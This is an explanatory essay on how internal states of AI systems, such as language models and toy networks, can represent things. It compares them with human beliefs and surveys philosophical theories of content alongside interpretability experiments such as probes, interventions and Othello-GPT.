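# Representations in artificial systems: how they differ from human beliefs and from what sentences can say

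## Representations, beliefs and the content of sentences

A representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. The metal strip in an old-fashioned thermostat bends as the room warms, and its bend stands for the temperature. Patterns of numbers inside an artificial neural network (a program that learns a task from data instead of following rules someone wrote) seem to stand for words, places, people and the positions of pieces on a game board. Most philosophers of mind think that, in the central cases, a human belief is also a representation in the believer's head, according to *Belief* (2006), a survey of the field in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But beliefs have many features that the bend in a metal strip lacks, and it is an open question how many of them a network's states share.

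Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that engineers often use "representation" for any pattern of activity in a network that correlates with some feature of the input, or that merely sits between one stage of processing and the next. Philosophers usually also require that the state can be wrong. A thermostat above a radiator may register 75 degrees in a 60-degree room, and it makes sense to say that it has the room's temperature wrong. Smoke correlates with fire, but smoke from a theatre's fog machine does not misrepresent anything. The stricter sense is the useful one for comparing machines with believers, since beliefs can be false.

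### Vehicle, content and attitude

Any representation has a vehicle, the physical or computational state that does the representing, and a content, which is how the world must be for the representation to be correct. The philosopher Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, illustrates the distinction with an adding machine. Certain physical states of the machine count as the numerals "2" and "3", and when the machine is in those states, its mechanism drives it into a state that counts as "5". This explanation is entirely causal and concerns only vehicles. The machine counts as adding only when someone interprets the numerals as numbers. A representation has effects only through its vehicle, because a content such as the number three cannot turn a gear.

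The same content can have very different vehicles, such as ink or a voltage, so one cannot infer the features of a content from the features of its vehicle alone. For example, the word "red" is often printed in black, and a list of five thousand numbers in a network need not represent five thousand things.

Content also leaves open what attitude a person takes to it. Take the content that a war has begun. If an official believes it, she will close the border and warn the embassies. An official who wants it, and knows that it has not happened yet, may look for a pretext. A planner might suppose it during a meeting, work out that fuel would run short within a month, and leave believing only that *if* a war began, fuel would run short. All three have the same content in mind, and their attitudes to it account for nearly all the difference in what they do next. The attitude also determines what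 counts as a failure. If there is no war, the believer is mistaken, while the person who wants one only has an unsatisfied wish. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because beliefs ought to match the world and desires don't have to.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes between an AI system that believes a war has occurred and one that has a war as a goal. A researcher who found only the content inside the system could not tell whether it belonged to a belief or a goal. The researcher would learn even less from finding only the concepts. If the concepts KILL and HUMANS are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

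Attitudes can also come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainty that a claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four.

Even a thermostat shows a faint version of the split between content and attitude. Its reading and its setting both concern the temperature of the room. When the reading is 60 and the setting is 70, the device heats the room until it matches the setting, and it never changes the setting to match the room. Chalmers treats the reading as a representation and the setting as a goal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* would put the difference in the content, distinguishing indicative content, which informs, from imperative content. The choice matters little here as long as we distinguish the reading's job from the setting's.

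Whether the reading is also a *belief* depends on the theory of belief one accepts. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), thought that ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively. He credited a thermostat with exactly three beliefs: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. Chalmers speaks more cautiously of "generalized propositional attitudes", a category that includes readings and settings without implying that the device has a mind.

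### Propositions and "that"-clauses

What a person believes, wants or supposes is usually called a proposition. An English speaker who says "Snow is white" and a German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" use different sentences to express the same proposition. Propositions are true or false in their own right, and sentences are true or false because of the propositions they express. Advocates of propositions agree on this but disagree about what sort of thing a proposition is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) sets out two main answers.

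On one view, a proposition has parts and is structured like a sentence. The proposition that Jason loves Patty has a part for Jason, a part for loving and a part for Patty, arranged in a certain way. The same parts arranged differently make a different proposition, that Patty loves Jason. Some theorists say the parts are concepts, while others say they are the things themselves, such as Jason and the relation of loving.

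On the rival view, propositions have no parts. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been, and a proposition is the set of all the worlds in which it is true. Someone who believes that it is raining in Oslo takes the actual world to be one of the worlds where it is raining there. The theory is elegant, but it implies that there is only one mathematical truth to believe, because mathematical truths all hold in every possible world and so are the same set. Anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 would then also believe that there is no greatest natural number, yet many children know the first and not the second. Treating propositions as structured avoids this problem, because the two have different parts.

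For the study of machines and animals, however, the coarser theory has an advantage. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings can be accurate or inaccurate, but it is far from obvious that the map divides into a subject and a predicate. Chalmers suggests that its content can still be described as a set of possible worlds, those in which the surroundings match the map, or perhaps as a spatial structure. On this view, a state can have content that is not structured like a sentence.

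In ordinary speech, people report beliefs with a clause that begins with "that". The pattern is "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude, and P a sentence that expresses the proposition, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". Replacing a name in P with another name for the same person can make a true report false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* explains. Lois Lane, who does not know that "Superman" and "Clark Kent" name the same man, believes that Superman is strong but does not believe that Clark Kent is strong. The logician Gottlob Frege, who first posed the puzzle in 1892, concluded that names inside such a clause refer to the believer's way of thinking of the man, not simply to the man.

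Sometimes, though, the wording of a belief report reflects only how the speaker thinks. Suppose Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics." Alice does not think of Smith as "I". So a "that"-clause may show how the subject thinks of a thing, or only how the speaker does, and the grammar does not show which. This seldom causes misunderstanding between people who share a language and most of their concepts, but the risk is greater with a machine. It is reasonable to say "The thermostat registers that the room is at 60 degrees", even though the concepts of a room and a degree are the speaker's own.

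### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. Much of this revision happens through a mechanism called attention, which adds information from other tokens to each token's list, in proportion to their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from "class" to the list for "it". The numbers the network computes at a layer are called its activations at that layer. The network uses the last layer's activations to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "To be or not to", most of the probability might go to "be". To write, the model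 chooses a likely token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

The activations depend on the input and on a very large set of numbers called weights, one for each connection in the network. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a body of text and code that often runs to trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Engineers do not choose the individual weights or decide what a particular pattern of activation will stand for, so researchers have to find out afterwards what the patterns stand for.

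Pretraining yields a model that can continue almost any text but is poor at following instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, first on examples of prompts with good responses and then on people's rankings of its answers, which favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. The most advanced models also learn at this stage to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Recent improvements in ability come increasingly from such later training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the international scientific assessment of that name. Millière and Buckner warn against arguing that because a model began by learning to predict tokens, that is all it does. Anyone who argues this overlooks the later training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system came to do.

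The difference between a network's weights and its activations roughly matches a much older distinction between dispositional and occurrent beliefs. Suppose Harry thinks that plaid ties are hideous. His belief is *occurrent* when the thought crosses his mind, perhaps twice a year. The rest of the time, even when he is asleep, the belief is only *dispositional*, in the way that salt in a dry jar is soluble. Something in Harry must persist between these occasions and bring the thought back when he sees a plaid tie. In a network, the weights persist. They stay the same from one input to the next, whereas the activations arise as the network processes a particular text and change when the text changes. This is why Chalmers locates a network's occurrent attitudes in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights.

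The match is not perfect, because a fact that a user types into a conversation changes no weights, but the model can use it as long as the text remains in its input. It would also be a mistake to picture the weights as a list of stored sentences. A person who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and a brain probably doesn't keep a separate record of each.

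One of the two main tools researchers use to find out what activations stand for is the *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to identify a feature from a network's activations. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with grammatical number. A model that has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" should prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Researchers collect the model's activations for many sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, train the probe to tell the two groups apart, and test it on new sentences. If the probe does well, the activations carry information about number, but the model may not use that information.

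An *intervention* addresses this gap. The researcher changes an activation, for instance by removing the information about number while leaving the rest as intact as possible, and looks for a change in behaviour. If the model then begins to write verbs that disagree with their subjects, as has happened in experiments of this kind, it had been relying on that information. Even together, a successful probe and a successful intervention do not establish that a state can be *wrong* about number, which also requires an account of what the state is supposed to track.

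### Where machine states and beliefs can come apart

A machine's state may differ from a human belief in how it is connected to the world, in its format, in the concepts it involves, and in its role in the rest of the system. A state may resemble a belief in one of these respects and be nothing like it in another.

The thermostat has the most direct connection to what it represents, because its strip bends when the air warms. A language model trained only on text has no such contact with warm air, and its states are connected to rooms and wars through sentences that people have written about them. People rely on what others say too, and hardly anyone who believes that Alpha Centauri is a star system has checked. But they also see and touch things, so they can sometimes find mistakes in what they read.

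Format is the way a representation is built. The thermostat's strip varies smoothly with the temperature it represents, and it has no separate parts for "the room" and "is cold". A sentence does have such parts, and a speaker can reuse them in other sentences. An activation is a list of numbers, which looks more like many thermostat readings than like a sentence. But patterns within the list might combine the way words do, and looking at the numbers doesn't show whether they do.

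Concepts are reusable parts of thoughts. Someone who believes that the room is cold can also think that the soup is cold, or wonder whether the moon is. A thermostat can't do this, so it is doubtful that it has the concept COLD, or any other. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing and can discuss whether soup or the moon is cold, so it is plausible that it has learned many human concepts. But pretraining reinforces any representation that improves the model's predictions, whether or not people have a word for what it represents.

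States also differ in what they do. The thermostat's reading has one job, which is to operate a switch. A human belief guides action in combination with whatever the person wants. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on belief, it also serves as a fixed point in deliberation, something to reason from wherever it is relevant. A language model's states can feed into answers, translations, computer code and plans, so in this respect they are much closer to beliefs than the bend in the thermostat's strip is. But a model continuing a novel in which a war has begun also has to keep track of the war if the next chapter is to make sense. Its state may have the same content as the official's belief, while its role in the system may be nearer to that of the planner's supposition.

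## How an internal state comes to be about something in the world

A tree usually adds one ring to its trunk each year, so the number of rings in a stump covaries with the tree's age when it died. Anyone who counts twelve rings can conclude that the tree lived about twelve years. But the tree had no beliefs about its age, and if it grew no ring in a bad season, the stump is not mistaken. Almost everything covaries with something in this way. Many theories of content still start from covariation because it connects a physical state to the world whether or not anyone interprets it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, these theories differ in how they separate the causes that fix a state's content from all its other causes.

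A theory of content must explain both why a state has any content and why it has one content rather than another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out. Philosophers have spent most of their effort on the second question, which is surprisingly hard.

### Covariation and information

The philosopher Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gave the strictest version of the idea. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

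P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, the probability of petrol is 1. The second half of the condition means that a signal carries no information about what was already certain.

Dretske had reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red (probability 0.91) and the information that it is heavy (also 0.91), but not that it is red and heavy, since the probability of both together might be below 0.9. Information could also be lost when one signal copied another, because two links at 0.91 each can reduce the overall probability to about 0.83. And someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even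 though the probability is 0.94.

Dretske's demand for probability 1 seems too strict, because any gauge's needle can stick. He replied that we calculate such probabilities by assuming stable conditions, such as a working needle, and ignoring the chance that these will fail. In *Probability and information*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes still thought the demand was a mistake, but not one fatal to Dretske's general plan.

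Weaker versions are easy to state. On one, a state R carries information about F if it raises the probability of F, so that P(F | R) > P(F). Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention this version as well as more general ones that use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Another standard measure is mutual information:

I(R; W) = Σ P(r, w) log₂ [P(w | r) / P(w)]

The sum runs over every pairing of a state r of the vehicle with a state w of the world. It is 0 bits when the two are independent, and it grows as each can be better predicted from the other. It measures how much information the vehicle carries about the world, but Dretske wanted to explain what that information is, its content. He observed that contents can't be averaged, since there is no average of the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married.

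### The fly, the bee and the smudge

Suppose a neural network receives video of a garden from a camera and closes a trap whenever an internal state, R, fires. A fly is in view 9% of the time, a bee 1%, and neither the other 90%. R fires with probability 0.95 when a fly is in view, 0.90 when a bee is, and 0.01 when neither is. The overall probability that R fires is therefore 0.95 × 0.09 + 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.1035. Flies account for 0.0855 of this, or about 83% of the firings. Flies and bees together account for 0.0945, or about 91%.

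| Candidate content | P(content given R) | P(R given content) | Mutual information with R |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.33 bits |
| a bee | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.03 bits |
| a fly or a bee | 0.91 | 0.945 | 0.38 bits |

If a state represents whatever it indicates most reliably, R represents "fly or bee" rather than "fly", because it is a better guide to whether there is a fly *or a bee* than to whether there is a fly. Closing the trap on a bee then involves no error, although we would naturally say that R represents flies and is wrong when a bee sets it off. If drifting seeds cause the remaining firings, R indicates "fly, bee or seed" even more reliably, and on this account it is never wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this famous as the disjunction problem. Better data would not solve it, because every fly is also a fly or a bee, so the longer description can never be less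 probable than the shorter one.

We might turn the probability round and ask what is most likely to set R off. The probability is 0.95 for flies and 0.945 for flies or bees, because bees lower the average. But between the fly and R there is light, a lens and a pattern of pixels. Suppose R fires with probability 0.98 when a certain dark smudge appears among the pixels and 0.01 when it doesn't, and a fly produces the smudge 97% of the time. The probability of R given a fly is then 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.01, or about 0.95. The probability of R given the smudge is higher, at 0.98, so by this test R represents the smudge. Other numbers give the same result as long as flies affect R only through the smudge and sometimes fail to produce it, because the probability for flies is then an average of the probability with the smudge and the lower one without it.

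The distance problem, often called the distality problem, is the question of which link in the causal chain a state represents. It matters for people too. Someone who sees a chair across the room walks over and sits on it, which would make no sense if she saw a pattern on her own retina instead of the chair.

In *Disjunction and Distality*, the philosophers William Roche and Elliott Sober examined eight basic theories built only from causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them, to see whether any could solve both problems. Some solve either the disjunction problem or the distance problem, but none solves both. Roche and Sober found one formula that passes both tests, which compares the square of a content's probability before and after the state occurs. They have little confidence in it, and it fails if flies and bees each make R more likely, as they do in the garden. They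 would like philosophers to keep looking, but most others have concluded that a theory of content needs something besides probabilities.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor proposed that some causes of R depend on others. Bees set off R only because flies do, and the network mistakes bees for flies. If flies stopped setting off R, bees would stop too. But if the network learned to detect stripes and bees no longer set off R, flies still would. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. In his theory, R represents Fs if it is a law that Fs cause R, and anything else that causes R does so only because Fs do. The dependence has to hold now, not just in the past. Otherwise the saliva of Pavlov's dog might represent food, since the bell makes the dog salivate only because food already did.

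These conditions don't require a designer or a history, so a network could meet them whether it was trained, programmed by hand or produced by accident. But it may not meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objection that a microelectrode could activate the brain state for dogs whether or not dogs could. Activating a state directly takes some effort in brain science, but researchers who study networks do it routinely, and it makes R "fire" regardless of what flies do.

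Lookalikes are also a problem. People once could not tell jadeite from nephrite, a different mineral, and called both jade. At that time, anything that stopped jadeite from causing thoughts of jade would have stopped nephrite too, so neither mineral's effect depended asymmetrically on the other's. The same is true of flies and bees if R responds to a dark smudge they have in common. The smudge then seems to be the most basic cause, because it would still set off R if flies changed their appearance.

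Fodor's critics also ask what would make the link from bees to R depend in this way on the link from flies to R. Fodor can't answer that R means "fly" and that bees resemble flies, because his theory is supposed to explain what R means.

### What a state is for

Dretske had a different remedy, based on function. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water in a certain place, even if the mapmaker made a mistake and the place is dry, because mapmakers gave blue ink the function of indicating water. Nobody assigns functions to neurons, but Dretske thought that learning could. When a child learns what birds are, with an adult to correct her, she develops a state that has the function of indicating birds. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the state has failed to perform its function, and she has a false belief.

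Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, so there is no clear point at which responses start to count as errors. He also pointed out that an aeroplane would have set off the child's "bird" state during the lessons too, if one had come along, so we could just as well say that the child learned "bird or aeroplane". These objections are easier to answer for a neural network. Its weights often stop changing on a known date, and if a correctly labelled aeroplane had appeared in training, the algorithm would have treated the output "bird" as an error and adjusted the weights. But the labels come from people who already know what a bird is, and Fodor's complaint was that such theories rely on what the teacher has in mind.

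Most philosophers who appeal to functions try to explain them without relying on a teacher. They take a thing's function to be what earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because pineal glands were selected for doing so. Since a thing can fail to perform a function of this sort, error is possible.

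Ruth Millikan, one of the first to build a theory of content on this idea, looks mainly at how a representation is used. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. Diving has helped beavers survive because slaps have coincided with danger often enough, so a slap means danger. Most slaps could even be false alarms, because an unnecessary dive does a beaver little harm. Similarly, a signal from a frog's visual system makes its tongue shoot out. This has kept frogs alive when the signal corresponded to food, so the signal means that there is frog food at a particular spot. The theory also addresses the distance problem, since frogs survived by eating the food, and the signal is therefore about the food rather than the image on the frog's retina.

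Karen Neander, who also based content on selection, looked instead at what the visual system was selected to respond to. A frog's eyes can detect small, dark, moving things but not nutritional value, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had. So Neander concluded that the signal represents something small, dark and moving. Neander added a condition to rule out the retinal image as the content, because the system responds to patterns on the retina as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round.

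A frog that snaps at a black pellet flicked past it has made a mistake on Millikan's account but not on Neander's. Neander's account does allow for stranger mistakes, such as a brain-damaged frog snapping at the experimenter's hand. It also fits better with how scientists study frog vision, since they want to know which visible features the frog detects. Millikan's account explains why snapping was useful, but it can give states odd contents. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called the kimu, some of which acquire a mutation that makes them enjoy seeing red. These kimu climb a hill each dawn to look at something red, which happens to take them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at that hour. The mutation spreads only because it protects them. Millikan accepts that the kimu's state represents the absence of snorf, although a kimu might not recognise a snorf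 standing in front of it.

### Training as a history of selection

Language models did not evolve by natural selection, so their states would represent nothing if only evolution could supply functions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) gives this as a reason to look beyond evolution, since learning from feedback can also stabilise some ways of succeeding and so give internal states content. Millikan, Dretske and David Papineau, another early proponent of function-based theories, all allow that functions can come from learning. Goldstein and Levinstein contend that the training of language models meets the requirement for a selection process.

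Unlike natural selection, which works on populations where some variants leave more offspring than others, the usual training algorithm adjusts a single network a little at a time, keeping what reduces the error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Justin Garson that would cover this case. On his proposal, selection can consist in some things lasting while others do not, even if nothing reproduces. Garson had neurons in mind, but the proposal seems to fit a network's weights at least as well.

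It is harder to say what a language model's states were selected for. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) contrasts two stages of training. In pretraining, the error depends only on which token came next in the text, so a likely continuation is not penalized for being false. In fine-tuning, answers tend to be penalized for being false or incoherent. A state shaped only by pretraining might therefore have a function that concerns only words, while fine-tuning could give the same state a function that concerns what the words are about.

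Neander's condition about means and ends makes the difficulty worse. She formulated it for perception, where the frog responds to light as a means of responding to prey. In pretraining, the order seems to be reversed, because if a model comes to keep track of Paris, the training rewards this only as a means of predicting text. Millikan's approach is more permissive, because what matters is what the model's states had to correspond to for its predictions to succeed. If the model predicts sentences about Paris well because some of its states correspond to the city's layout, that correspondence could be part of the explanation, though whether text alone can connect a model to a city is a further question.

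*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises the more general objection that selection can fix a signal's content only if something downstream already uses the signal in an organised way, and that function-based theories take this organisation for granted. When a network's training begins, its weights are usually random, and the later layers don't yet use any signal in an organised way. The objection therefore counts against these theories as accounts of how representation first arises. It is much weaker against applying them to a trained network, where the later layers do use what the earlier ones compute.

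### Functions that designers assign

An engineer can also decide what a state is for. A column of mercury in a glass tube responds to both temperature and air pressure, but it is a thermometer if people make it to measure temperature. If a change in pressure then shifts the reading, the result is an incorrect measurement of temperature rather than a correct measurement of something else.

Functions assigned by a designer cannot explain how content first arose, because they depend on the designer's own thoughts, which already have content. Philosophers call content that depends on people's thoughts in this way "derived". A percent sign also has derived content, since it means what it does only because people agreed to use it that way. Derived content may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a device can be wrong about something.

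The designers of a neural network have only limited authority over what R represents, because training determines what R responds to. Suppose the engineers want the garden network to detect flies, but in every training picture the fly sits on a green leaf. The network learns to fire R when it sees the leaf. The engineers will say that R is for detecting flies and is wrong when it fires at a leaf with no fly on it. Neander's theory seems to imply that R is a leaf detector that works perfectly, since it responds to leaves and was never sensitive to flies. The engineers have a stronger case on Millikan's theory, because closing the trap helped only when a fly was there. So even a complete record of the training would not settle what R represents until we had chosen a theory.

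### Exploiting correlations and structure

Nicholas Shea, a more recent defender of this family of theories, asks what a system achieves and how its internal states help it do so. On his view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a system with representations produces some outcome robustly, in varied conditions and from varied inputs. Evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised that outcome, though a designer's purpose can take the place of this history. The system produces the outcome through internal states that are usefully related to the world.

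The rings of a tree do not meet these conditions, because the tree does nothing with the number of its rings. The garden network meets them if it catches flies in sun and shade and from different angles, and if training stabilised this success. R's correlation with flies then explains the catches, so R represents flies, and it misrepresents the bee as a fly. Some critics think Shea's conditions are too easy to meet. A plant that closes its flowers both when the air cools and when the light fades already has a minimally robust outcome. Shea's theory may also face a problem that frogs raise for Millikan's. The trap works only on flies that are too slow to dodge it, so perhaps R represents slow flies rather than flies in general.

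Besides correlation, a system can exploit a correspondence in structure. On a map, the distances between dots correspond to the distances between towns, and travellers use this correspondence to plan a route. Artiga (2026) defines a structural representation, roughly, as a mechanism that uses such a correspondence between its vehicles and some domain to accomplish a task. In a network, the vehicles could be activations for different cities, with nearby cities having similar activations. If two cities were far apart but their activations were close together, the network would misrepresent the distance between them.

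"Uses" and "task" are the most important words in that definition, because correspondence is as easy to find as covariation. Five pebbles in a row correspond to the first five kings of a dynasty, and also to the last five. A street plan of a town built on a grid fits many other towns equally well, so something besides its structure must make it a plan of that particular town. Artiga doubts that the notion of correspondence can do what recent theorists want it to do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that two networks can arrange their activations in similar ways while responding to different properties of their inputs.

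### Use and inference

Causal theories explain little about how a state could represent addition or negation, since neither can cause anything. A more promising approach is to look at what a system does with the state. Suppose a system moves from a state P-*-Q to P and to Q, and from P and Q together back to P-*-Q. The star could hardly mean anything but "and". Theories of inferential role, also known as conceptual role theories, extend this idea from logical words to concepts generally. On this view, the concept BACHELOR is the one that allows a thinker to infer, among other things, that someone is an unmarried man.

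These theories make it easier to attribute meaning to language models, which draw many inferences but have never seen anything. Some critics call such models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they stitch together likely sequences of words without connection to what the words mean. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, this criticism works only if meaning depends on a connection to things outside language. If meaning consists in relations among a system's own states, a model could have it.

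Inference alone often fails to determine what an internal state is about. If A is warmer than B and B is warmer than C, then A is warmer than C. The same holds for "heavier", "older" and "richer", so if a system made only these inferences, we couldn't tell which relation it represented. More inferences help, but if every inference contributes to a concept's content, two networks whose training differed slightly may have no concepts in common, and neither may two people. Defenders of the view that inferences fix content can count only the central ones, but then they have to say which ones are central.

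A state can also be used to guide action. In Papineau's theory, the content of a belief is, roughly, the condition that guarantees that acting on it will satisfy the desires behind the action. If I want food and a certain belief sends me to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. My success also depends on being right about where the fridge is, so Papineau has to compare whole sets of beliefs to work out what each one contributes. He also has to start with the content of desires, which he takes to be what they were selected to bring about. The garden network has something like a goal, since training stabilised its fly-catching, and R's content would be whatever condition makes closing the trap a success. To apply the theory to a language model, one would first have to find the model's goals. Interpretationists would ascribe beliefs and desires together, to the model as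 a whole, to make sense of its behaviour.

### The same network in two worlds

In most of these theories, what a state represents depends partly on things outside the system, a view called externalism about content. Suppose one network is trained in a garden where the small dark insects are flies, and another on an island where they are beetles that look exactly like flies on camera. If both networks start with the same random weights and receive the same pixels in the same order, they end up with identical weights and compute identical activations for any picture.

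On Millikan's and Shea's theories, R represents flies in one network and beetles in the other, because catching flies explains the first network's success and catching beetles explains the second's. On these theories, if someone moves the island network to the mainland, it will misrepresent every fly as a beetle, while its twin represents the same flies correctly. On Neander's theory, R has the same content in both networks, something like "small dark moving thing". R also has the same content in both if content depends only on inferences inside the network. Some philosophers accept both results, saying that R refers to different things in the twins but has the same "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside each network.

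Even plain covariation depends on the surroundings. If the original garden network is moved to a garden with 9% bees and 1% flies, and nothing else changes, the probability of a fly given R drops from 0.83 to about 0.10, and the probability of a bee rises to about 0.81. If externalism is true, a researcher with a complete list of a network's weights and activations might still need to know where it was trained to say what its states represent. The same is true of a copy of a trained network, because its weights result from the same training.

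In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical double of himself formed by a chance collision of particles. Swampman would talk just as Davidson did, but standard function-based theories imply that he has no beliefs, because he has no history. Many people find this incredible. Some defenders reply that intuitions about such a far-fetched case don't show what content is, just as finding it easy to imagine water that was not H₂O didn't show what water is. Others drop the requirement of a history.

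The case is only somewhat less far-fetched for networks. With extreme luck, a random number generator could produce the weights of the garden network. If functions can come from learning, this network could acquire some as soon as it began to learn from feedback. But if its weights stay fixed, it learns nothing and could catch flies for years without representing them. Its owner would presumably keep it running because it caught flies, though, and on Shea's view that might be enough history to give it functions.

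## Testing what a network's states represent

Theories of content disagree about whether a state that responds to flies represents flies, food or small dark things, but most share three requirements. The state must carry information about the thing it represents, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent that thing. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned these requirements into experiments on language models. She intends the experiments to suit Millikan's theory, Neander's theory and theories of inferential role alike.

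### Singular and plural subjects

Harding first divides the network at one of its layers. The layers up to that point turn a sentence into activations, and the later layers turn the activations into a prediction. She then asks whether the activations at the dividing point represent some property of the sentence, such as whether its subject is singular or plural (Millière and Buckner's example).

To test for information, researchers train a probe for number. Its score on new sentences puts a lower limit on the mutual information between the activations and the subject's number:

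I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural) and h is the activations. H(Z) is the uncertainty about number without the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. If half the subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of a probe's error, rises as the probe gives the right answer a lower probability. Its average cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so if a probe's average error is 0.1 bits, the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about number. Harding favours small, simple probes because she wants the probe to stand in for the network's later layers, and a powerful probe might extract information in a way that those layers could not.

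To test whether a model uses the information about number in its states, researchers erase that information. If the model was using it, the model should get worse at choosing between singular and plural verbs. Suppose that after "The man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the erasure leaves each of them at 50%, the model has lost the difference between a singular and a plural subject. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it is still treating the subject as singular, and the erasure must have damaged something else.

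An intervention can produce the expected result for the wrong reason. Erasing grammatical number might also scramble the information about which words belong together, leaving the model unable to identify whether "man" or "children" is the subject. Harding proposes training further probes for properties such as sentence structure and checking that the intervention barely changes their outputs, though nobody can do this for every property. Researchers can also compare the intervention with a random change of the same size, which shows how much damage to expect from any disturbance of that size.

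Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found that how closely a feature tracks a piece of information can be a poor guide to how much the model uses that feature. The experiments tested GPT-2 small, an old model with 124 million parameters, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were far more active when one particular name was the right answer. Removing one of these features lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 points, compared with an average preference of about 3.7. But the model still chose correctly on 98% of the prompts when fifteen of them were removed at once, and the most selective features tended to have weaker effects.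 The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so the rest could also have carried information about the names.

A state misrepresents grammatical number when it normally indicates number but takes the wrong value in a particular case and causes an error in later layers. A state that carries no information about number does not misrepresent it. Suppose the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the probe classifies the activations as plural, researchers can shift them until it classifies them as singular, changing as little else as possible. If the model then writes "is", Millière and Buckner would take this as evidence of misrepresentation. If the probe classified the original activations as singular, the state at that layer was right and the mistake arose later.

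Whether the state was wrong depends on what it is for. Harding makes an explicit assumption about this by stipulating the task. Relative to the task of making verbs agree with their subjects, the state was wrong. Without such an assumption, no experiment can rule out that the state represents "there is a plural noun nearby" and was correct about the cabinets.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation too narrow. For example, the same state might help a model choose English verbs and translate into French, and we would want to call it one representation. The paper also drops the requirement of error, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a success or a failure by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes tests for beliefs, finds the requirement redundant for its own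 purposes. The experiment seems worth doing even if the definition doesn't require error, because it is the only one of the three that starts from the model's mistakes and can locate where they arise.

### The network that learned Othello

Grammatical number is a property of text, but in 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for something that did not appear in their network's training text. They used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

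Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a network called Othello-GPT was trained on bare lists of squares, such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", without the rules or a picture of the board. Othello has far too many possible games to memorise, but the network learned to give legal moves a high probability. Researchers then trained probes to tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, which is impressive because the lists don't give the colour of any disc, and a disc may change colour several times in a game.

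Later work by Neel Nanda and colleagues, among others, showed that linear probes could read the board from the network's activations and that the network used this information. When researchers altered the activations to flip one square, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This largely meets Harding's requirement of use. To test for error in her sense, researchers could take cases where the network predicts an illegal move, check whether the probes show a wrong board, and see whether correcting the board in the activations corrects the move.

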